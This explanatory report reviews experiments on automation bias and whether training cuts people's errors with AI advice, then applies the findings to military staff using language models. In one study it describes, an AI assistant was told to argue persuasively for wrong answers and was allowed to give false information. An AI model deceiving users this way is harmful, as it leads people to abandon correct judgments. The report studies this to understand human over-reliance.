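| AI knowledge score, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Guessing between the two possible answers would give a practice score of 50%, so many members of the public may not have understood the task or tried very hard. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, so accepting it is hardly a bias. The cadets could usually see the right answer for themselves. They may also have been more motivated, because aircraft identification is closer to their future work.

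The logit model adjusts for practice score, sex, age, beliefs about AI and AI background, and the cadets' advantage remains. But five practice rounds give only a rough measure of ability, and the model does not adjust for country, motivation or the year of the survey. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so many of the cadets had probably spent years using chatbots that the public sample had never seen. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. This explains why people's ability to do the task would not have changed, but their willingness to accept a machine's advice could have.

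The model also provides some evidence against AI education as the explanation. If knowing more about AI protected people, those with a stronger AI background should have made fewer errors, but the model showed no significant link. However, the background score is a crude measure, based on two quiz questions and participants' own accounts of their experience. It may also miss relevant parts of a military education, such as practice in making decisions under pressure.

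Cadets may simply be less willing to change their minds. They switched answers about half as often as the public, and did so almost as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1%) as from an AI (6.5%). Such reluctance would protect them from wrong advice from any source, but it would also make them reject correct advice. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure appears to include people who already had the right answer and kept it, so it does not settle the matter.

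One result suggests that the cadets were using judgment rather than being stubborn. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the source had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still being tested. The public made almost no distinction between the two. It is sensible to consider how well a system has been tested, but doing so could not help in this experiment because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

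The researchers write that West Point's training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, but that they "cannot definitively prove that within the confines of this paper". They also say the causal mechanism is beyond the paper's scope. In their conclusion, they suggest more optimistically that education and training can reduce some of the biases associated with AI advice. Given the differences between the groups, the more cautious statement fits the evidence better.

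The task also left out much of what makes verification difficult on the job. Participants had only seconds for each picture, but unlike the Berlin students, they had no side tasks to distract them. Cadets typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants had no chance to revise an answer when no advice arrived.

Time pressure alone can make reliance on AI more harmful, even among experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone first and then, two weeks later, with an AI system that was not a language model. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct estimate after receiving inaccurate AI advice. A time limit did not make this more common, but it made the resulting estimates less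 accurate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, whereas more experienced pilots in the accountability experiment made more errors.

### Random tests of warnings and failures

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) avoids the main weakness of the West Point comparison by randomly assigning a remedy. In the study, 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent on-screen warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

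Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The confidence interval is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled how often they switched. The students also rarely followed the advice, which left little for a warning to correct.

The researchers gave every case signs of both diagnoses, so the advice contradicted the student without being plainly wrong. A student who switched had not necessarily made a commission error. The result is therefore better evidence of whether a standard disclaimer makes people discount a chatbot than of whether it helps them catch mistakes.

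A larger experiment varied whether the assistant had failed before. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 420 students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. An AI assistant then advised the students on five of the questions. On the first four, it argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one.

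The fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly varied whether students learned the correct answer after each question, and whether they discussed the question with the assistant or saw only a one-line hint. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

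| Form of advice | Learned the correct answers? | After four correct answers from the assistant | After four wrong answers from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Failures made a large difference only when students found out about them. Students who never learned that their assistant had been consistently wrong were no better protected than those whose assistant had been right. The gap of 48% to 38% is in the opposite direction from what one would expect, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

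Students in the Berlin experiments could always discover the aid's failures, and the newer result suggests that the training depended on this. Users of a language model may not get such feedback in ordinary work, so they could see many wrong answers without learning from them.

The difference between 67% and 21% overstates how much exposure to failures would help, because it compares students who knew the assistant had failed four times with students who knew it had succeeded four times. Among students who never learned the answers, and so had no clear record of its accuracy, about 43% followed the wrong advice in conversation. Students who knew about the failures made this error about half as often. That is still a large effect, but these students had just seen the assistant fail four times in a row within a single session.

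The exposure also seems to have taught general distrust more than how to recognise a wrong answer. In the first of the paper's four experiments, all 123 students learned the correct answers, and the assistant argued for the right answer on the final question about half the time. Students adopted its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

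Students had little confidence on these questions. Even after the assistant had been wrong four times, 61% of students accepted its answer to the fifth question. The instructions had told everyone that the assistant might not always be correct and that they should think critically, so this general warning was clearly not enough.

Jones and colleagues did not test whether students would check advice against another source, because they told students not to look anything up during the initial questions and excluded those who reported using outside sources. The assistant was also designed to be unusually persuasive. In the first experiment it was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, instructed to argue as effectively as possible and allowed to give false information. A model that makes an honest mistake might argue less forcefully when a user objects. Still, conversation was much more persuasive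 than a bare hint, with overall switching rates of 42% and 17%, respectively. Tests with one-line advice, such as the West Point study, could therefore underestimate how often people follow a chatbot's wrong answers.

### Courses before using a language model

The closest test of a course taken before using a language model was at a French school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave some pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils also practised judging and revising prompts. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini.

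For half the problems, the suggested prompt left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems.

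This is encouraging because the workshop had not rehearsed the science problems and the pupils had two days to forget what it taught. But the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not individual pupils at random. They also had to exclude 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, and those who remained may have been more diligent. The poor prompts mostly led to vague or incomplete answers, which may be easier to question than complete but wrong ones.

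*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) randomly assigned adults to an AI-literacy exercise, but it studied persuasion rather than errors in advice. The 141 people who role-played training a language model rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards than the 133 in the control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because both had read about AI's limitations. Neither self-rated literacy nor trust shows whether someone would catch a mistake.

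Having people make their own judgment before they see AI advice may be an alternative to a course. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment from 2026, found that trainee teachers who did this were less susceptible to misleading advice. The experiment used multiple-choice scenarios, and the paper does not claim that the procedure improves real classroom decisions. The West Point participants also committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which may have kept error rates down in both groups. The physicians in Qazi's trial could consult ChatGPT whenever they chose.

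## Why the training effects were partial and uneven

The table lists the main simulator comparisons, including the accountability experiment with airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers and the Berlin experiments with engineering students. Where it gives two percentages, the first is the error rate with the remedy and the second is the rate in the comparison group.

| Participants | Remedy | Omission errors | Commission errors | Main weakness |
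|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots flying alone | Accountability for performance and strategies | No significant effect | No significant effect | All the pilots may already have felt accountable |
| 181 students | Accountability for accuracy or overall performance | Fewer | Fewer | The instructions also told students what mattered most |
| 96 student crews in three groups | Verify order | No significant effect | 55% against 64%, not significant | Too small to rule out a modest benefit |
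| The same 96 crews | Bias briefing with verify order | No significant effect | 43% against 64% | Published statistics conflict, and nobody retested the students |
| 24 airline crews | Training about automation bias | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | Too few crews |
| 23 engineering students | Missed alarms in training | 18% against 80% at the first missed alarm | About 74% in both groups | Very small groups |
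| 24 participants | False diagnoses in training | Not tested | Five errors in all, effect unclear | Too few errors to compare |
| 88 engineering students | One false diagnosis early in the session | Not tested | 5% against 20% | The final failure came within about two hours |

Only accountability for accuracy or overall performance reduced both commission and omission errors. The briefing reduced only commission errors, and exposure to missed alarms reduced only omission errors. Some of this unevenness is probably noise, because three of the experiments had 24 or fewer crews or participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Several other explanations could also account for parts of the pattern, and the existing data allow rough tests of them.

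### Directives as reminders

A wrong directive may remind a student who has just heard about commission errors to look at the gauge. If the aid misses an event, the student has to think of looking without a prompt, while busy with the joystick. This would explain why the briefing helped with commission errors and not with missed events, but it is an inference from the results, and Skitka's group did not test it.

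Catching unannounced gauge events also took far more looks than checking the aid's directives. An indicator stayed in the red zone for ten seconds, so to be sure of catching every event, a student had to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 200 times over four trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. The aid prompted each check of a directive, and there would have been only about 44 of these if the trials were as long and busy as in the basic experiment. Students were able to look frequently, though, since those who worked without an aid in the basic experiment missed only 3% of the unannounced events.

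The Berlin experiments offer some indirect support. Students there had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute without a reminder, and Manzey and colleagues counted an entry as on time if it came within five seconds of the minute. Students with the most automated aid became more punctual as soon as the aid took over the repairs. Those with less automated aids improved more slowly, and those without an aid hardly improved at all. People seem to remember an unprompted task better when they have less other work. Pilots who are told in a briefing to scan the instruments more still have all their other work to do.

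Two results fit this explanation less well. The word "Verify" beside each directive was a reminder, yet it made no difference. Perhaps briefed students already took the directive itself as a reminder, while the others had no reason to heed the word. Exposure to missed alarms, however, sharply reduced omission errors without any prompt. People can evidently learn to scan unprompted, but the Berlin students learned it by practising on faults that the aid had missed, whereas the Illinois students had only been told to do it.

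The briefing may also have reduced omission errors by too little for the experiment to detect. Student crews missed 31% of the unannounced events but followed 54% of the wrong directives, so omission errors had less room to fall, and the experiment would usually have failed to detect a one-third reduction in them. Researchers could test the reminder explanation by sounding a tone at random times and asking students to scan the gauges whenever they heard it. If a missing prompt is the problem, a briefing should reduce omission errors more with the tone than without it.

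### Failing to look or discounting what they see

People can follow a wrong directive because they do not check the gauges. They can also check the gauges, see that they disagree with the aid, and trust the aid more anyway, which psychologists call discounting. Training that tells people to check the gauges may reduce the first error, but it does not help people who have already seen the reading and dismissed it.

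Skitka tested for discounting with three written scenarios that gave students the readings from both the aid and the gauges and how often each was right. The students did not have to look for this information, so any who still favoured the aid could not have done so because they lacked it.

In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The flight management computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka modelled this dilemma on the checklist study of 1992. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, once for every combination of three computer reliabilities, three gauge reliabilities, and a near or distant airport. The reliabilities were 50%, 80% and 90%, although Skitka gives the highest as 99% in some places. Following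 the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1.

The average score was 0.01, so students chose the computer's engine about half the time. The standard deviation was 0.35, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.09. The upper end corresponds to following the computer in only 55% of choices. When one source was more reliable than the other, the great majority of students followed the more reliable one, whether the airport was near or far.

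However, the students' individual averages formed two peaks, at −0.33 and 0.33, rather than clustering around zero. Skitka concludes that some people systematically prefer automation while others prefer gauges. The peaks may instead reflect a much weaker tendency to favor one source only when both were equally reliable. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges in six, and the two were equal in six. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and chose the computer in every tie, would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for an average of (12 − 6) ÷ 18 = 0.33. Choosing the gauges in every tie would give −0.33.

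Skitka repeated the test with a car's on-board computer (69 students, average score −0.01) and a nuclear power plant's computer (61 students, average score 0.04). Scores varied more in the power plant scenario, so its result is compatible with a preference for the computer of up to about 0.2, or 60% of choices. None of the three scenarios gives evidence of such a preference.

Skitka infers that people in the earlier experiments acted without checking the gauges, which would make both omission and commission errors failures of vigilance. Skitka finds this encouraging because training and better displays can get people to notice more information. If people noticed the information and discounted it, interventions would be very hard to devise.

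The scenarios are good evidence that students did not regard computers as generally superior to gauges, but weaker evidence about what people do in front of a moving display. The experimenters made sure that every student knew what each source recommended, and nobody had to steer or interpret a reading. In a simulator, a person can also look at a reading and fail to take it in, which the scenarios could not detect.

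Many of the Berlin errors seem to have come from students who opened every reading they needed but did not take in what it showed. Skitka was probably right that discounting is rare, but the remaining errors happen when people look without paying attention as well as when they don't look at all.

By a rough estimate, students would still follow at least 26% of wrong directives even if an order to verify made them all look at everything. This assumes that they follow 64% under normal instructions, as in Illinois, and that two in five of those errors happen after they have looked at all the relevant information, as in Berlin. The figure for Skitka's task may be lower, because its gauges were easier to read than the life-support system's displays.

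Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid that reported whether ice had formed on the wings or the tailplane. One version also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with a correct aid than with none, but fewer with an incorrect one, mainly because they followed it even though they could feel the aircraft moving in ways that contradicted it. The drop was larger when the aid recommended a response. Pilots can feel an aircraft move without opening a display, so a simple failure to look is an unlikely explanation for their errors.

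Radiologists cannot avoid looking either. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

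| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not include ratings made without a suggestion, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping. A mammogram also needs much more interpretation than a gauge, so a suggestion can influence what a radiologist sees in it, even if the radiologist looks carefully and discounts nothing.

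Experience gave these radiologists some protection, but more experienced pilots made more errors in the accountability experiment. The kind of experience may matter. Veteran radiologists have spent years judging images, often without an AI system's suggestion, while veteran airline pilots have long worked with alerting systems that are nearly always right.

### A preference for doing something

The car and power plant scenarios revealed another reason for commission errors. In both, one source indicated a need to act and the other did not. In the power plant scenario, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges were normal for half the students, and the gauges indicated overheating while the computer detected no problem for the other half.

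Students tended to follow whichever source called for the shutdown, whether it was the computer (average score 0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). In both cases, they chose to shut down the reactor a little more than two-thirds of the time. The tendency was stronger when Skitka told them that an overheating reactor could release harmful radioactivity. Students in the car scenario also preferred to act, by stopping the car, when they were in a safe neighbourhood, but had no preference in an unsafe one.

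Most wrong directives in the simulators also called for action when the instruments showed no need for it. Some commission errors may therefore come from a readiness to act on any sign of trouble, from a computer or a dial. A briefing about over-reliance on aids does not address that readiness, which could be one reason briefed students still followed so many wrong directives. This readiness cannot be the whole explanation, because in the 1992 checklist study both sources indicated an engine failure and differed only on which engine had failed.

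Skitka calls this preference an action bias, but acting on the less reliable source can be sensible. Suppose that a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, while gauges that are right 90% of the time indicate none. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand and the two sources err independently, the probability that the reactor is overheating is:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31%

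Few people would accept a 31% chance of a radioactive release to avoid several hours without electricity. The trade-off would be different if overheating were very rare, but students had no information about how often it happened.

The same reasoning does not excuse the airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message, because acting on the message alone was wrong by the standard they gave in the questionnaire afterwards.

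### When a check costs more than it saves

Checking takes time and attention away from other work, so people may skip checks because they are not worth the trouble. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh's rule that monitoring should match a system's reliability implies that some apparent complacency is good judgment. A simple way to express the argument is that a check is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that a message is wrong, *d* is the probability that the check reveals the error, *L* is the loss if nobody notices it, and *c* is the cost of the check.

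For example, suppose that one message in 1,000 is wrong, a check takes 30 seconds, and checks catch nine errors out of ten. Checking 1,000 messages takes 500 minutes and catches 0.9 errors on average, or more than nine hours of checking per error caught. That is worthwhile if the error would shut down a healthy engine, but not if it would make a position report slightly late. If one message in 20 is wrong, catching an error takes only about 11 minutes, so checking is worthwhile even for much less serious errors.

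Missing a failure therefore does not prove that someone was complacent. A person who sensibly checks one message in ten will miss nine errors out of ten. To call someone complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how much checking is right. Moray and Inagaki called checking that meets this standard "eutactic".

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes missed checks to competition for attention. On this account, people miss a check because they are occupied with something else, not because they consider it and decide against it. This does not refute Moray's argument, because a second task also gives people more reason to skip each check. A student has to look away from the joystick task to glance at the gauges.

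The Berlin group's click records are a better reply, because they let the researchers identify insufficient checking even when it did no harm. The researchers defined a complete check as one that covered the readings needed to test a diagnosis, but this standard does not establish that every diagnosis warranted a complete check. The students were explicitly told to cross-check every diagnosis, however, so leaving out part of a check at least violated their instructions.

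Students checked less when checking took more effort. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a diagnosis required two readings, 93.1% when it required three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch the result. Students with the most automated aid were the most likely to leave out these adjustments. Over time, students also opened fewer readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening nearly all the essential ones. Many still followed the false diagnosis at the end, even though this way of saving effort seems sensible. The group that skipped the most steps on difficult faults did not follow the false diagnosis significantly more often than the others.

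Moray's argument also fits much of the comparison table. Accountability for accuracy gave students a reason to care about errors, which raises *L*, and they made fewer. Accountability instructions had no detectable effect on airline pilots, who already had a great deal at stake. An early failure gave the Berlin students a reason to raise their estimate of *p*, and they checked more afterwards. The order to verify changed none of these quantities and had no significant effect. The bias briefing fits less well, since it gave no information about the aid's reliability but still reduced commission errors. It may have convinced students that such errors mattered to the experimenters.

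Other results count against the idea that people match their checking to the aid's reliability. In Skitka's basic experiment, students estimated on average that about 18% of the aid's directives were wrong, yet they followed 65% of the wrong ones. By their own estimate, roughly one check in six would have caught an error, and each check took only a glance at the same screen. The students may have cared too little about accuracy to check, but that cannot explain the airline pilots' response to the false fire message, because an unnecessary engine shutdown is serious and the other fire indicators were available. The effort of checking probably explains why people look less often at routine messages, but it does not explain the most dangerous errors well.

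### Lessons tied to one failure

Exposing students in Berlin to automation failures helped them mainly against the kind of failure they had experienced. Holding students accountable for accuracy had a broader effect because it gave them a reason to get every response right, no matter how the aid failed.

The evidence that lessons about one function do not carry over to another is only suggestive. Bahner and colleagues found almost equal rates of commission errors in students with and without exposure to missed alarms, but each group had only 11 or 12 students. With groups that small, the result is compatible with a true difference as large as about 35 percentage points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a real carry-over from one error to the other.

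In the basic experiment, students who estimated that the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer omission errors (−0.35). This overlooked result suggests a more general suspicion. Skitka describes the students who thought the aid most reliable as the least likely to make errors, but the negative correlations mean that the students who thought it least reliable made the fewest errors.

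The suspicion could have caused the better performance or resulted from it. A student who distrusts the aid may check the gauges more and so avoid both errors, and a student who checks often will discover more of the aid's failures and remember them. The aid in Skitka's task showed all its messages in one corner of the screen, whereas the Berlin aid had an alarm light and a separate written diagnosis. Students may find it easier to distrust one function and trust another when the functions look different.

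Jones and colleagues tested an AI assistant whose only function was to argue for an answer. Students seem to have learned to distrust it without learning to recognise its wrong answers. Experiencing failures may therefore teach people which function to doubt, but not how to tell when it is wrong. To learn that, trainees probably need to practise finding the evidence that contradicts the aid.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

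Later writers often cite Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review for its conclusion that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two researchers also concluded that the bias affects teams as well as individuals, and they pointed to design as a way to reduce it.

The conclusion is correct in that no remedy in the table eliminated the errors. The lowest error rate was 5%, after one early false diagnosis. One of the groups included in that figure made no errors, but it had only 22 students, and a true error rate of up to about 15% could produce the same result. None of these experiments was large enough to show that a remedy had removed the bias, even if it had.

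Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that training about automation bias reduced commission errors, and students in the Berlin experiments made fewer errors after experiencing a failure of the aid. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results do not support the conclusion that training and instructions have no effect.

Timing may partly explain the strong wording. The review appeared in June 2010, and Reichenbach and colleagues reported the experiment with 88 students the same year, so Parasuraman and Manzey may have written their conclusion before they could consider the clearest evidence that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors. In the 2012 article, Manzey and colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure for automation bias effects", but they still endorsed the 2010 review's explanation of the bias.

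These positions are compatible. If automation bias comes largely from where people direct their attention, a warning may do little, because people can understand it and still be busy with something else when the aid fails. Experiencing a failure can change what they attend to, as the extra checking in Berlin suggests.

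## What the experiments imply for briefing staff officers on language-model errors

Staff officers gather information for a commander and turn the commander's decisions into plans and orders. Much of the job is reading and writing documents, which language models can do quickly, though they sometimes make mistakes. The simulator experiments involved neither staff officers nor language models, so applying their results to staff work takes some guesswork.

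### How staff officers use language models

In December 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, opened a website called GenAI.mil to its workforce, initially with a version of Google's Gemini. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to make AI part of their daily routine (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). The department later added Grok and ChatGPT, and it recommends ChatGPT for "document-heavy" unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). By June 2026, more than 1.6 million of the department's roughly three million personnel had used the site, according to its digital and AI office (CDAO, 2026).

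Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie describe in detail how their brigade staff used AI in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The brigade, part of the 101st Airborne Division, was on an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The lead planner stood at a map and described the operation aloud for 20 minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The staff also used AI to extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order, draft timelines and come up with awkward questions about the plan. The staff completed three full orders in about 23 hours each, faster than most brigades manage in such exercises.

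The Fort Polk staff devised the courses of action themselves, but the Army is also testing AI for this task. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental planning program. In a wargame at the Army's staff college, an AI agent found blind spots in student officers' plans, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*.

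However, adoption is uneven. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) writes from experience as a staff officer that typical Pentagon staff still make charts, write papers and give briefings much as their predecessors did in 1956.

### What training the US military offers and requires

US personnel can take free live or on-demand courses on the GenAI.mil tools. The Department of War described them as "designed to build confidence in using AI". A briefing on automation bias has nearly the opposite purpose, though one course could teach both how to use the tools and what errors they make.

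GenAI.mil also displays a reminder to double-check everything it produces. This reminder is in effect an order to verify, and in Skitka's experiment neither such an order nor the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced students' errors.

The law requires narrower training. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) gives the department until 18 December 2026 to add the cybersecurity challenges that AI poses to its mandatory cybersecurity training. Those challenges are a different subject from relying too much on AI's answers. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, that the Pentagon is also making AI a "fundamental requirement" in training for its cybersecurity staff.

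A more general requirement may follow. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 7 December 2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was working on "very basic" requirements. Each state's National Guard runs its own AI training, according to NGAUS's *Smarter Tools Smarter Force*.

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Provision G of the declaration says that states should train everyone who uses military AI, or approves its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, so that these people can make sound judgments and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

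The provision does not specify what the training should contain or how a state would find out whether it worked. A government could therefore claim that almost any AI course complies, including one based on a remedy that had no detectable effect in the experiments.

The Pentagon also has few people to work on the problem. GAO, Congress's auditor, recommends in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* that the CDAO address its shortage of staff for responsible AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing this work had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

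### The two errors in staff work

Suppose a language model drafts an intelligence estimate, which is a staff's assessment of the enemy, and places an enemy battalion in one town, although the reports in the same folder all place it elsewhere. An officer who copies the model's location into the final estimate makes a commission error.

Suppose a language model summarises 40 overnight reports and leaves out the one about a damaged bridge. An officer who reads only the summary may make an omission error and send a convoy over that bridge.

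Section chiefs at Fort Polk caught several false statements in their staff's AI drafts. Some units had the wrong designations, some phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate an advance) were inverted, and some travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The AI had also invented plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order. Any of these errors could have led to a missed meeting between units or to soldiers firing on their own side.

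The travel times fit a known weakness. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Donovan, a language-model system for military staffs, was poor at calculating and at reasoning about geography.

The captains do not mention any missing facts. Their tools may have left out nothing important, but readers can also overlook a gap in a polished draft more easily than a wrong name. A list of the errors a staff caught cannot show how many it missed.

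Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 came close to producing both errors. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame in which a team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound, but after 30 minutes the players realised that it ignored limits on resources. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." An order to check would not have helped, because that player already had the information that contradicted the plan.

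In the other exercise, student strategists wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and only the facilitator noticed. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the model's inability to reason about the unfamiliar. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan. Donovan's model, GPT-4o, is also old by now, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Still, the omission in the AI's answer didn't prompt any of the students to ask about Taiwan.

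### A worked example

Suppose that a language model's summary contains six false statements and lacks six important facts, and that the staff have the means to discover all twelve problems. If officers made errors at the same rates as the students in Skitka's briefing experiment, the results would be:

| | Normal instructions | Bias briefing |
|---|---|---|
| False statements accepted, out of six | 3.84 | 2.59 |
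| Missing facts unnoticed, out of six | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Total errors, out of twelve | 5.69 | 4.44 |

The briefing would prevent 1.25 errors out of 5.69, a reduction of about 22%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these rates in staff officers who use language models.

The figure is uncertain even for students. The confidence interval for the briefing's effect is about 0.4 to 2.1 fewer false statements accepted, which corresponds to a 7% to 37% fall in total errors. The table also uses the all-crew average for missing facts, 1.85, in both columns, so it would not show a small effect on them.

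The benefit also depends on which mistakes the model makes. At the same rates, a briefing would reduce total errors by 30% if the output had ten false statements and two missing facts, but by only about 10% if it had two false statements and ten missing facts. A headquarters that mainly uses a model to summarise long documents should therefore expect less from a briefing than one that uses it to draft text from material the staff already know.

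A good model might make only one false statement in a document. At the students' rates, a few minutes of instruction would reduce the chance of someone accepting it from 64% to 43%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but 43% is still too high a risk for a decision such as sending out a convoy.

### Gauges and sentences

Some of the findings probably apply to staff work. Students, airline pilots and physicians all followed wrong advice, and nothing suggests that staff officers would be immune. In several experiments, participants followed the advice after being told that the aid could be wrong.

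The error rates are much less likely to carry over. Skitka's students could check a directive by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, and they knew that the gauge was always right. A staff officer often has neither advantage:

| Statement from the model | What an officer can check it against | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A unit's designation in a draft order | The higher headquarters' order | Finding the right passage |
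| The travel time between two points | A map and the planned speed | Redoing the calculation |
| An enemy unit's current location | Recent reports | The reports may be old or contradictory |
| What the enemy intends to do | Nothing certain | The answer may never become known |

Pfaff (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Fighting with Data*, an Army War College study. If an image-recognition program identifies a tank, a person can look at the image. People often can't check a language model's answer this way, because the facts they would compare it with don't exist yet or are out of reach. Nobody can know in advance whether a proposed plan will work, and even a failed plan may have been the best one available. People then tend to judge the answer by how well it fits their own experience, which Pfaff warns can reinforce their biases.

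Officers therefore cannot fully follow a briefing that tells them to "verify everything." It could instead tell them which statements they can check against a reliable source and which are judgments they have to argue about.

Checking also takes longer for staff officers than in the student experiment, where checking every directive would have taken only a few minutes. If an estimate contains 60 factual statements and an officer needs three minutes to trace each one to a report, checking them all takes three hours. Checking only the ten that could change the plan takes half an hour.

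Omissions may be an even bigger problem in staff work. When the students' aid failed to announce an event, the event was still visible on the screen, but an officer who reads a summary may never see a report the model left out. To find everything that is missing, the officer would have to read all the original reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

The way a language model presents its answers may matter too. The Fort Polk captains warn of "hidden confidence", meaning polished, correctly formatted military text that is factually wrong. Unlike a cockpit message, a language model can also respond when a user questions its answer. Students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues adopted wrong answers much more often after a conversation with an AI assistant than after a one-line hint.

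The aids also differ in quality. Skitka's aid probably failed on about a quarter of events, and a current model may do much better on routine documents. But a staff that rarely sees errors gets little practice at catching them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied.

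### Reasons for optimism

Staff officers might do better than the experiments suggest. Pilots have seconds or minutes to respond to an alert, while the Fort Polk staff had most of a day to complete an order. The captains argue that AI gave them more time to think because they spent less time formatting documents and keeping them consistent. A staff could use some of the hours saved to check the AI's output.

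A headquarters has people with different expertise, so an engineer officer may notice a wrong bridge classification that an intelligence officer would miss. The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught errors in the drafts. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, although nobody knows whether their training was the reason.

Reviewers in the Fort Polk case could also check the AI's draft order against their memory and notes, because the AI had written it from the planner's own words, which they had just heard. Many staff tasks do not allow this check. Officers who ask a model to summarise documents they have not read, for example, have no memory or notes to check the summary against.

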